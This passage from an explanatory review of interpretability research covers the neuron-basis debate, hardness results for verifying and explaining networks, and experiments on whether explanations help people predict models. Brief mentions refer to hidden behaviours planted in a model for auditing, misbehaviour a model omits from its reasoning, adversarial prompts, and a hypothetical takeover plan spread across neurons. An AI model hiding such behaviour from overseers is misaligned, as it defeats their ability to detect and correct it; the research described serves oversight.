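The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose these prompts themselves, so the share for ordinary text could be lower or higher. Even in successful cases, they wrote, the diagrams captured only a small part of what the model was doing. For instance, the diagrams show what information attention carried from one token to another, but not why attention connected those two tokens. A diagram for 36 + 59 describes only one output. Extending it to all two-digit sums takes further tests, and it doesn't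 show how the model does unrelated tasks, such as writing a letter.

Some researchers have since returned to neurons. A language model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are the hidden layers between its attention steps. In the preprint *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons in these layers are as sparse a set of units as the items of sparse autoencoders. They built a tool that traces circuits directly on the neurons. This avoids one source of error, because the circuit's parts belong to the original network rather than to a trained imitation of it.

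### Cammarata's case against superposition

The dispute became public on 15 October 2026, when Cammarata, who had produced some of the original evidence, withdrew his interpretation of it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis and that researchers can read most neurons directly. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He revised it on 30 October; the figures given here are from the first version.

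His most famous example is the cat-and-car neuron. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes him as saying he had seen its pictures hundreds of times before spending a few seconds asking what they had in common. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activity. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

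The pictures that don't activate the neuron are useful evidence, because the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a difference between flames and shells. But a description as broad as "pointed things" can be made to fit many examples after the fact. It would be more convincing if people could use it alone to sort new pictures into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. The 2020 description also mentioned cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped.

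Cammarata makes a similar correction to the circuit in which a car signal spread over dog neurons. Under superposition, later neurons should recover the car signal from the combination of dog neurons. He reports that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right form. His team had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which he attributes to weaknesses in the network's design and in the tools. With a better design but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron might respond to all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

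He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Another neuron fired on "pr", Bengali text, and strings of encoded characters. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

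These histories explain why one neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, but they are less helpful for predicting what those inputs will be. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not guess that it also fires on "do it yourself", so the reader has to learn each additional input separately.

### What a pole is

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent.

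A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. The neurons in many current language models are slightly more complicated than those in the hand calculations earlier. Each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activity is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g is 3, the activity is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −5, the gate is nearly closed, and the activity is about −0.07 when u is 2. A neuron with an open gate can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and its positive and negative activity can play different roles.

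Counting by pole is reasonable because the rest of the network can respond differently to positive and negative signals, but it also makes the count more lenient. A neuron that is positive for cats and negative for taxes has two poles with one clear meaning each, although most people would say that it mixes two subjects. The toy model with four concepts in two dimensions stored them in opposite pairs like this. Each of its poles had one meaning, even though the model was a clear example of superposition.

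A high proportion of clean poles also does not establish how the layers share information. According to its published configuration, Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, about 1.6 million in all. Every neuron adds its output to the same running list of 5,120 numbers, which each layer reads. At most 5,120 directions in this list can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap. Concepts could therefore be in superposition in the list even if each neuron had a single clear label.

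### Why 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable

The figures from 2023 and 2026 were measured too differently to show that researchers went from understanding almost no neurons to understanding nearly all of them.

| Study | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose activity GPT-4 could guess from a label, with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
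| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles judged to have one main job | about 90% |
| Cammarata, as reported by Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL | Neurons in a random sample of 500 judged to have one main meaning | about 70% |

The 2023 measure required a label to predict how strongly a neuron responds to each token. The 2026 audit tests whether the inputs that activate a pole belong together. A neuron may pass the second test and fail the first, for instance if it clearly responds to ships but far more strongly to some mentions of them than to others. *I Can See Everything* calls the work a solid contribution but says that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison.

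The sample of 500 at least concerns the same model as the old figure. Its sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, which cannot explain the difference between 1.7 and 70 per cent. Better labels and a looser standard probably each explain part of the difference. Scoring the new labels by the old correlation would show how much each contributes.

According to Cammarata, the result depends on the activity threshold. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an analyst who includes weak activity finds more subjects that activate it than one who counts only the strongest activity. He says that 97 per cent of the neurons he examined more closely did not respond strongly to an arbitrary mixture of subjects, but the samples were small. He doesn't think a single score is important, and says he included one because early readers wanted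 a rough number.

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The disagreement is partly about words, since both men could accept that one neuron fires on "iy" and on "do it yourself" but differ on whether to call that one job.

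### Three tests on one model

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), replaces some of these judgements with measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token.

For each token, they first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activities in the selected experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. For example, a loss of 2 would rise to 2.058, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. An average can hide larger damage on rare tasks, but the result suggests that someone reading the model can ignore most weak activity when explaining ordinary text.

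Tigges and colleagues next examined what makes each neuron fire and which later parts of the network use its output. They grouped the occasions on which a neuron had similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that had by far the largest effect on the output. Comparing connections is a better criterion than comparing the activating texts, because it concerns how the network uses the neuron. They still found exceptions, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

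For the last test, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a judge model used to distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time. This accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and accuracy is 95 per cent for both kinds of passage, the judge would usually find that passage but also wrongly pick out about 50 others.

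A harder version of the test replaced the neuron's real activity with activity simulated from its description. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73 per cent as much of this damage as the best possible simulation could. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is difficult with a wrong description.

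Goodfire published the essay and the companion paper on its own website, not in a peer-reviewed journal. The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to IBTimes UK, investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

### Reading what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to the running list that the layers share. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that links patterns inside a model to words it might say. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment that supports such translations. When researchers replaced the internal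 pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from eight to six.

One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model is active when the text concerns the author of the Gospel of John and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the activating texts did not mention John.

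Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1 per cent figure concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so it is not equivalent to Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent. The John neuron passes that test easily. Yet someone who knew only that it promotes "John" could not predict that it would respond to a passage about passwords unless they also knew the name of the program. Following a circuit therefore requires separate labels for a neuron's input and its output.

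The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether labelled neurons are useful. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had fallen short in much the same way the year before. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Both posts appeared on an Anthropic blog without peer review.

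### The number of neurons behind one token

The finding that a model can do without 92.2 per cent of its activities came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post of 28 November, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family in which every neuron is available for every token.

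| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to predict each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons needed to predict a single token would take 33 days without a break, at ten seconds each.

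Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage is a stricter limit for them. A limit of 2.9 per cent lets a model with a loss of 3 get worse by 0.087, but one with a loss of 2 by only 0.058. A fixed absolute limit might give a smaller increase.

In the original work, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Inneratom-ai calculates that their model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent, when this expert is counted. If all the neurons compete together to be kept, the model needs 12 per cent. Inneratom-ai's writers are anonymous and their work is also unreviewed. They have invited Goodfire to correct them, and plan a separate test of the claim about 90 per cent of poles.

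Another reply concerns the texts used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers want to understand models mainly to anticipate their behaviour in unusual situations, and calls for tests on nonsense, on patterns that appear only in the prompt, and on messages written to make a model misbehave. Labels that work on ordinary web text might fail on these inputs, just as the X-ray classifiers failed at new hospitals.

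*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also gives evidence from image models against using neurons as the unit of explanation. It compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which a network's activity varies most. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand. The result shows that readable neurons are not guaranteed, but it may not apply to current models, because AlexNet is old and Cammarata argues that newer designs have more readable neurons.

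### From labels to the whole function

The evidence for labels is now fairly strong, at least for the strongest activity of most neurons in the open models examined so far. The exact share of neurons depends on what counts as a single job, and independent researchers have not yet checked it. The evidence for circuits is narrower. Researchers can trace some of the steps behind some outputs, and their interventions confirm that those steps matter, but no study has traced all the steps behind a typical paragraph.

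Nobody has stated the whole function of a large language model, and labeling every neuron would not provide it, because the output depends on how neurons act in combination. The 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and any pair might act together in a way that neither label suggests. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world.

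Cammarata, by contrast, argues that the work should get easier as researchers label more neurons, because each new explanation has to fit those around it, as in a crossword. This is plausible for neurons with strong and frequent effects, but less clear for the many weak activities that researchers set aside, which together still affect the loss. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's earlier warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The crossword argument also depends on there being one correct solution, but the XOR network with six hidden neurons had tens of thousands of interpretations that passed the usual tests.

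Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but its priorities shifted substantially over the preceding year, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding its cause. Lindsey explains the change by the urgency of these problems and does not claim that full understanding is impossible.

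## Mathematical limits on explaining a network

Anthropic's interpretability team left open whether anyone could fully understand a large network. Computer scientists have studied the narrower problem of how much work it takes to answer a particular question about a network. They have proved that, under a widely held assumption, for several natural questions no method can give a quick answer for every network.

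### What makes a question hard

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size n of the problem. They call it fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If a method needs n³ steps, for example, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps is not fast in this sense. Its work doubles every time n grows by one, so even a much faster computer can handle only slightly larger problems.

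Suppose a puzzle has any number of on-off switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Anyone can check a proposed setting quickly, but 30 switches have more than a billion settings. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" is quick to check, given the right evidence. The puzzle is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

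NP-completeness concerns how efficiently a single method can solve every puzzle, so many individual puzzles may still be easy. For example, if every condition requires at least one switch to be up, putting all the switches up solves the puzzle.

### Checking one property of a ReLU network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking even a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The task is to determine whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a forbidden range. They worked with prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An engineer would want to know that such a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

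The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. For any one pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a single linear formula, which standard software can check quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. With 30 ReLUs, that is 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 patterns, which would take about twelve days to check at a thousand per second. With 40, it would take about 35 years. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

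The number of cases does not prove that the question is hard, because a clever method might skip most of them. The stronger argument is that a network can encode the switch puzzle. Write 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. The neuron

max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

gives 1 if a setting breaks the condition above and 0 if it meets it. With one such neuron per condition, the sum of their outputs is the number of broken conditions. A few more neurons can rule out switches that are halfway up. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when the network can output zero, so a fast method for checking every ReLU network would also solve every puzzle.

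### Linear models, trees and networks compared

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues used such classes to test the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than networks. They considered models that make a yes-or-no decision from on-off inputs. For a single decision, they asked what is the smallest number of inputs one must change to reverse it, and what is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee it, whatever the values of the others.

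| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees it | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a linear model, we can answer both questions by ranking the inputs. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for meeting four criteria and approves a loan at 5 points. An applicant who meets all four has 10 points. Losing the 4-point criterion leaves 6, still enough for approval, but losing the 3-point criterion as well leaves 3, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is failing two criteria. Meeting those same two criteria guarantees approval, since they give 7 points alone.

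In a tree, the smallest change is also easy to find. For each endpoint with the opposite decision, one counts the answers on the path that differ from the applicant's, and the lowest count gives the smallest change. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision is harder, because the set has to block every path to the opposite decision. One input may block several paths, so the best choice depends on the combination. This task is easier in a linear model, where the inputs can simply be ranked.

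Even checking whether a proposed set of inputs guarantees a network's decision is hard, because the remaining inputs can take so many combinations of values. Finding the smallest such set belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Most computer scientists believe the hardest problems in this class would stay hard even for a machine that could answer every NP question instantly.

A third question is how many of the possible applicants would get a loan if some inputs are fixed. Counting them exactly is fast for a tree but intractable for a linear model or a network. A fast method can approximate the count for a linear model, but probably not for a network. Barceló and colleagues also found, under further assumptions, that the smallest change is harder to find in deep networks than in shallow ones, for example with 36 layers instead of six.

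These results measure the work relative to the size of the model, which favours trees. If a staircase light has 30 switches, and flipping any one of them always changes the light, a tree needs a separate endpoint for each of the 2³⁰ settings, but a network needs only 30 hidden neurons. A method that is fast relative to the size of that tree still takes more than a billion steps. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have captured what people mean by interpretability, and they note that their analysis covers only the worst case.

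### The hardness of finding circuits

Any subset of a network's neurons is a possible circuit, and 30 neurons have more than a billion subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output without the other neurons. This problem is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input. The search is still hard if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, or if the number of layers is limited.

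Researchers still find circuits in practice, often by removing one component at a time as long as the output hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues explain that such methods solve an easier problem. Removing neurons until the output changes, then putting the last one back, leaves a working circuit with at least one neuron it needs. The other neurons may be unnecessary, and the circuit may fail on untested inputs. Researchers have observed both faults in experiments.

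A search that removes neurons one at a time can also miss a much smaller circuit. Suppose three neurons contribute 1, 5 and −5 to an output of 1. Removing only the second changes the output to −4, and removing only the third changes it to 6, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together leaves the output at 1. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for automated circuit searches with provable guarantees.

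Trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easier to find than the theory suggests. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give conflicting results or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is weak, because the methods may be flawed.

### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Many tools score a network's inputs instead of searching through its neurons. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output, compared with a baseline such as a typical example or an all-black picture. The best-known scores are Shapley values, from game theory. They are calculated by changing the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each input's effect on the output across all the orders.

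Suppose a model scores a patient's risk based on two factors, smoking and asbestos exposure. In this invented example, the score is 0 with neither factor, 2 with smoking alone, 1 with asbestos exposure alone, and 7 with both. The baseline is a patient with neither factor.

| Order | Effect of smoking | Effect of asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 2 | 5 |
| Asbestos first | 6 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 3 |

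The two Shapley values add up to 7, the full difference from the baseline. The combination adds 4 points beyond the separate effects, and the Shapley values split those points equally between the two inputs. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

In the staircase light example, the baseline is both switches down, and the case to explain is both switches up, when the light is also off. Whichever switch is raised first turns the light on, and raising the other turns it off again. A switch's Shapley value is its average effect over the two possible orders. Each switch has an effect of 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values are zero, even though flipping either switch would turn on the light.

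### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. Second, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the example.

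Two small networks with one input show how the proof works:

P(x) = max(0, x)

Q(x) = 3max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − 0.5).

The baseline is x = 0 and the example is x = 1. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, so the single input must get a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x raises the output of P and lowers the output of Q. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which will happen.

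The theorem requires that the input can vary around the example and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. The class of models must also be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the example, it contains models that behave that way there and follow a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition. Then any test based only on the scores does no better in the worst case than tossing a coin. For instance, if a test correctly identifies every rising model at least 80 per cent of the time, there is a falling model that it correctly identifies at most 20 per cent of the time, which is no better than a biased coin that lands on "rising" 80 per cent of the time.

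The scores are reliable for a linear model, however. A simpler attribution, the slope of the output at the example, also correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since these might behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They checked whether attributions could predict whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on slopes near the example sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The image tests scored single pixels, so their results apply less to people who use attribution to find a whole region, such as the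 markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

Splitting a joint effect among separate inputs may be part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring each input separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scoring groups can help. In the smoking example, one could report 2 points for smoking, 1 for asbestos and 4 for the combination.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the goal is to detect whether a change of up to 5 per cent in one input can move the output by 1 per cent. By their formula, five random trials have a 92 per cent chance of finding such an effect. For ten inputs changed together, they estimate about 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach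 works only for someone who already suspects that a few particular inputs matter.

### What verification tools can handle

The usual reply to the hardness results, made by Katz and colleagues in 2017, is that real networks need not resemble the worst case. Their program proved several properties of the 300-neuron aircraft networks because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

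Current tools avoid much of the work by calculating bounds on the sum inside each neuron. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the sum inside max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) lies between 1 and 3, so this neuron is always on and doesn't need separate cases. If the bounds show that 22 of 30 neurons are always on or always off, at most 2⁸ = 256 cases remain. When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits one of the remaining neurons into its on and off cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

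*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It found a counterexample in 1,182 cases and proved the property in the other 1,982. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16. The competition still includes the aircraft networks and allows about two minutes for each of their problems, some of which originally took days.

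The competing teams vote on which problems to include, so the 94 per cent is not a success rate for networks in general. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. These receive each sentence as 30 numbers produced with the help of a language model, and the tools check only the classifier, not the language model. One test uses two image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed it kept them small to make verification easier. Other tests include larger networks with transformer parts, but those networks take only four or five numbers as input. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

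Hard cases also occur in networks that engineers have trained to be easy to verify. In one test, verification tools had to determine whether small changes to the pixels could alter an image classifier's answer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the best tool failed to solve 5 per cent of 60,000 problems. Widening the network raised the unsolved share from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent for one type of classifier but made no difference for another. This kind of training also reduces accuracy. The networks trained to withstand the largest changes classified only about 57 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the tool could guarantee a correct answer for about 35 per cent.

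The tools can be wrong. The program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but it is harder to check a claim that none exists. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

A verification tool also needs an exact property to check. If the network is small enough, the tool can determine whether changing the pixels of a corner marker could reverse the diagnosis for a given X-ray. But someone has to suspect the marker first, and the tool can't check whether the network recognizes pneumonia in general, because nobody has specified what pneumonia looks like in terms of pixels.

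## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

Complexity theory measures how much computation an explanation takes, but not whether people can use the result. Researchers test this by showing people a model or an explanation of it and asking them to predict the model's output on new inputs. Some experiments also test whether people notice when the model is wrong.

### A visible regression for flat prices

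In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested linear regression, which should be the easiest kind of model to read. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

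Participants saw one of four versions of the model. It used either two or eight inputs, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions, so differences in behaviour came from the way the researchers presented the model. The two-input version was

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

People who saw this formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, even worse than people who saw none. Adding up eight products mentally is hard, and one coefficient may have confused people because it lowered the predicted price for each extra room.

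Seeing the formula did not help people follow the model when they should have. On ordinary flats, people would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it. But when they saw the two-input formula, their answers were no closer to the model's prediction than those of people who saw the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden.

The researchers also invented a flat that the model prices badly, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom it would give $816,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, but not in every experiment.

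| Experiment | Participants | Design | Did visible coefficients reduce correction of the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People guessed the model's prediction, saw it, then estimated the price | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the prediction; half the people got a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

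The researchers suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the flat. People may also have stuck to the last number they had in mind. Those who knew the formula could work out the model's high prediction. The others often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower figure. The effect of the warning is consistent with distraction but doesn't prove it, since a warning helps anyone who missed the layout, whatever the reason.

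The visible coefficients did help the researchers themselves, who designed the flat with three bathrooms because they could see that the model overvalued bathrooms. A readable model can therefore help someone looking for its faults without helping someone using it to price a flat.

### Five ways of explaining a network

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested explanations of neural networks on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its output on new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted its output for an altered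 version of the input. The researchers chose cases on which the network was wrong half the time, so a student who always gave the correct answer would match the network only half the time.

They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a small linear formula to the network's outputs near one input.
- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output.
- The prototype method points to a similar training example.
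- The decision-boundary method lists changes that would reverse the output.
- The composite combines the other four.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME improved predictions on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 20. The prototype method improved predictions about changed inputs by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, so about one would look this clear by chance even if no method worked. The intervals are also wide, so the study may have missed benefits from other methods.

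In one failure, Anchor explained the network's positive rating of a review with a rule consisting of the single word "bittersweet". The changed review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied. Students could not tell from the rule that the network now rated the review as negative.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, on a scale of 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The composite was among the most highly rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

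### Heat maps from a network with random weights

Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps that colour each pixel by its feature attribution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes that learning should change.

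The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, but those from GradCAM did, as did maps of the slope of the output for each pixel. The researchers also trained networks on random labels, so the networks could only memorise their training examples. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant.

As the researchers randomised more blocks of layers, the signs of the integrated gradients scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks. The outline survives because this method, like several others, roughly multiplies each pixel's slope by its brightness. Suppose four neighbouring pixels of a white digit on a black background have the values 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the trained network's slopes are 2, 3, −1 and 4, the products are 0, 3, −1 and 0. With random slopes of −3, −2, 4 and 1, they are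 0, −2, 4 and 0. In both cases only the two white pixels stand out, so the map shows the digit whatever the network computes.

An explanation can persuade people without describing the model. If a viewer expects the network to rely on the bird in a photo, a map that outlines the bird seems to confirm this. Adebayo and colleagues obtained pictures strikingly similar to such maps from an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network.

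A method that fails the check may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains only one object, even a good map may resemble a random network's map, because there is little else to mark. In tests using pictures with two objects and networks trained to classify one of them, Guided Backprop marked the right object and passed.

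Written explanations can also be more convincing than informative. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. With GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain that could easily be due to chance in a study this small. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

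Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that also answered the second question. Some other explanations included a plausible detail that misled people. In one of the researchers' examples, the detail was a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, from which a participant inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

### Single neurons in larger vision models

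In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether people can predict how parts of a network respond to pictures. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online participants about 767 units (neurons and similar components) in nine image models. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then said which of two new pictures activated it more.

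People were right about 80 per cent of the time when they saw real photographs as examples, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Artificial pictures, optimised by a program to activate the unit, helped less. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet, which is also known as InceptionV1 and contains the cat-and-car neuron.

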